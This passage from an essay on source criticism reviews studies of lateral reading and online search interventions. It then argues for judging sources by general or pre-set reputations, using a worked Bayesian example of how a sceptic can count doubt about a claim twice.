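*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* compared the two approaches more directly in a German trial of 2,666 adults. Some learned to investigate news outlets by reading laterally, while others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both methods led to small improvements, though not all were distinguishable from chance. On average, lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim increased trust in trustworthy ones. Two weeks later, neither group was distinguishably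 better than people who had no training. A Swedish school study, described in AlphaGalileo's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions*, likewise found little improvement three months after the lessons.

Searching online to check a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed their data and concluded that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. The words people took from the article for their first search affected the quality of the results.

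One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians had this trouble when she researched the wage site. She typed in its name, with a stray space, and got a page of results, all from the organisation she was investigating. Anyone who counted those results as separate confirmations would have made the same mistake as the reader with 30 copies of the heater advertisement.

### The case for general reputations

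A source's general reputation can be useful even if its reliability depends on the subject, the kind of statement and the speaker's motives. Nobody has time to estimate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for every source on every claim, so a rough judgement that people use can be better than a precise one they never make. A fact-checker can often look up an organisation in a minute or two, and Fendt and colleagues suggest that lateral reading may work partly because it requires less reading than other methods.

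Reputations are also informative. A newspaper that corrects its mistakes and employs fact-checkers will probably be more accurate on most subjects than one that does neither. And a reputation that covers everything a newspaper prints gives its editors a reason to be careful about all of it, because an invented story about a film star could make readers trust its political reporting less.

The best argument for general reputations is that they make it harder to pick sources to suit a conclusion. Someone who judges a source afresh for every claim can always find a reason to distrust it when it says something unwelcome. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) shows that this can happen even to a learner who follows Bayes' rule. The learner's beliefs affect how reliable he thinks a source is, which in turn affects what he learns from it. After many rounds, he may give credit only to assessments that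 support the sources he already accepts.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a source is always right and a 50% chance that it answers "true" or "false" at random. It says that a claim is true, and a sceptic had given that claim a probability of 10%. Out of 400 cases like this, the claim would be true in 40 and false in 360. The source would say "true" in 120 of the 400, including 20 in which it is always right and 100 in which it answers at random. The sceptic should therefore lower the probability that the source is always right from 50% to 17%. Someone who had given the claim a probability of 90% should raise it to 64%. Both started with the same opinion of the source and heard the same report, but they will now treat its next report very differently.

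Neither of them has made a mistake so far. When a source says something improbable, that is some reason to doubt the source. The sceptic should still become more confident of the claim, because it is true in 30 of the 120 cases, or 25%. But he might first mark the source down to 17% because of what it said, and then use that 17% to weigh the report, which would raise the probability of the claim only to about 13%. This counts his doubt about the claim twice, and it is easy to do without noticing.

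If the sceptic had used a reputation he'd settled on beforehand for the source, he would have reached 25%. When people judge a source's reputation before they know what it says about the disputed claim, their judgment can't be a reaction to what it says. This is a good reason for intelligence services to grade the source separately from the information, even if the grade is crude.

A general reputation would still mislead the heater's buyer, who needs to treat the firm's admissions differently from its advertisements. She could instead use narrower reputations, such as one for what firms say in praise of their own products and another for what they say against them. These would account for motives and competence, and people could form them before seeing a particular statement.

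Judging a source's reputation topic by topic gives readers back some freedom to dismiss unwelcome reports. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's report on a bank could decide that the newspaper is good in general but weak on finance, or good on finance but weak on banks, and keep narrowing the category until it contained only that report. Preregistration deals with a similar temptation by having researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the results. The reader could likewise decide how far to trust the newspaper on banks before reading its report on this one.
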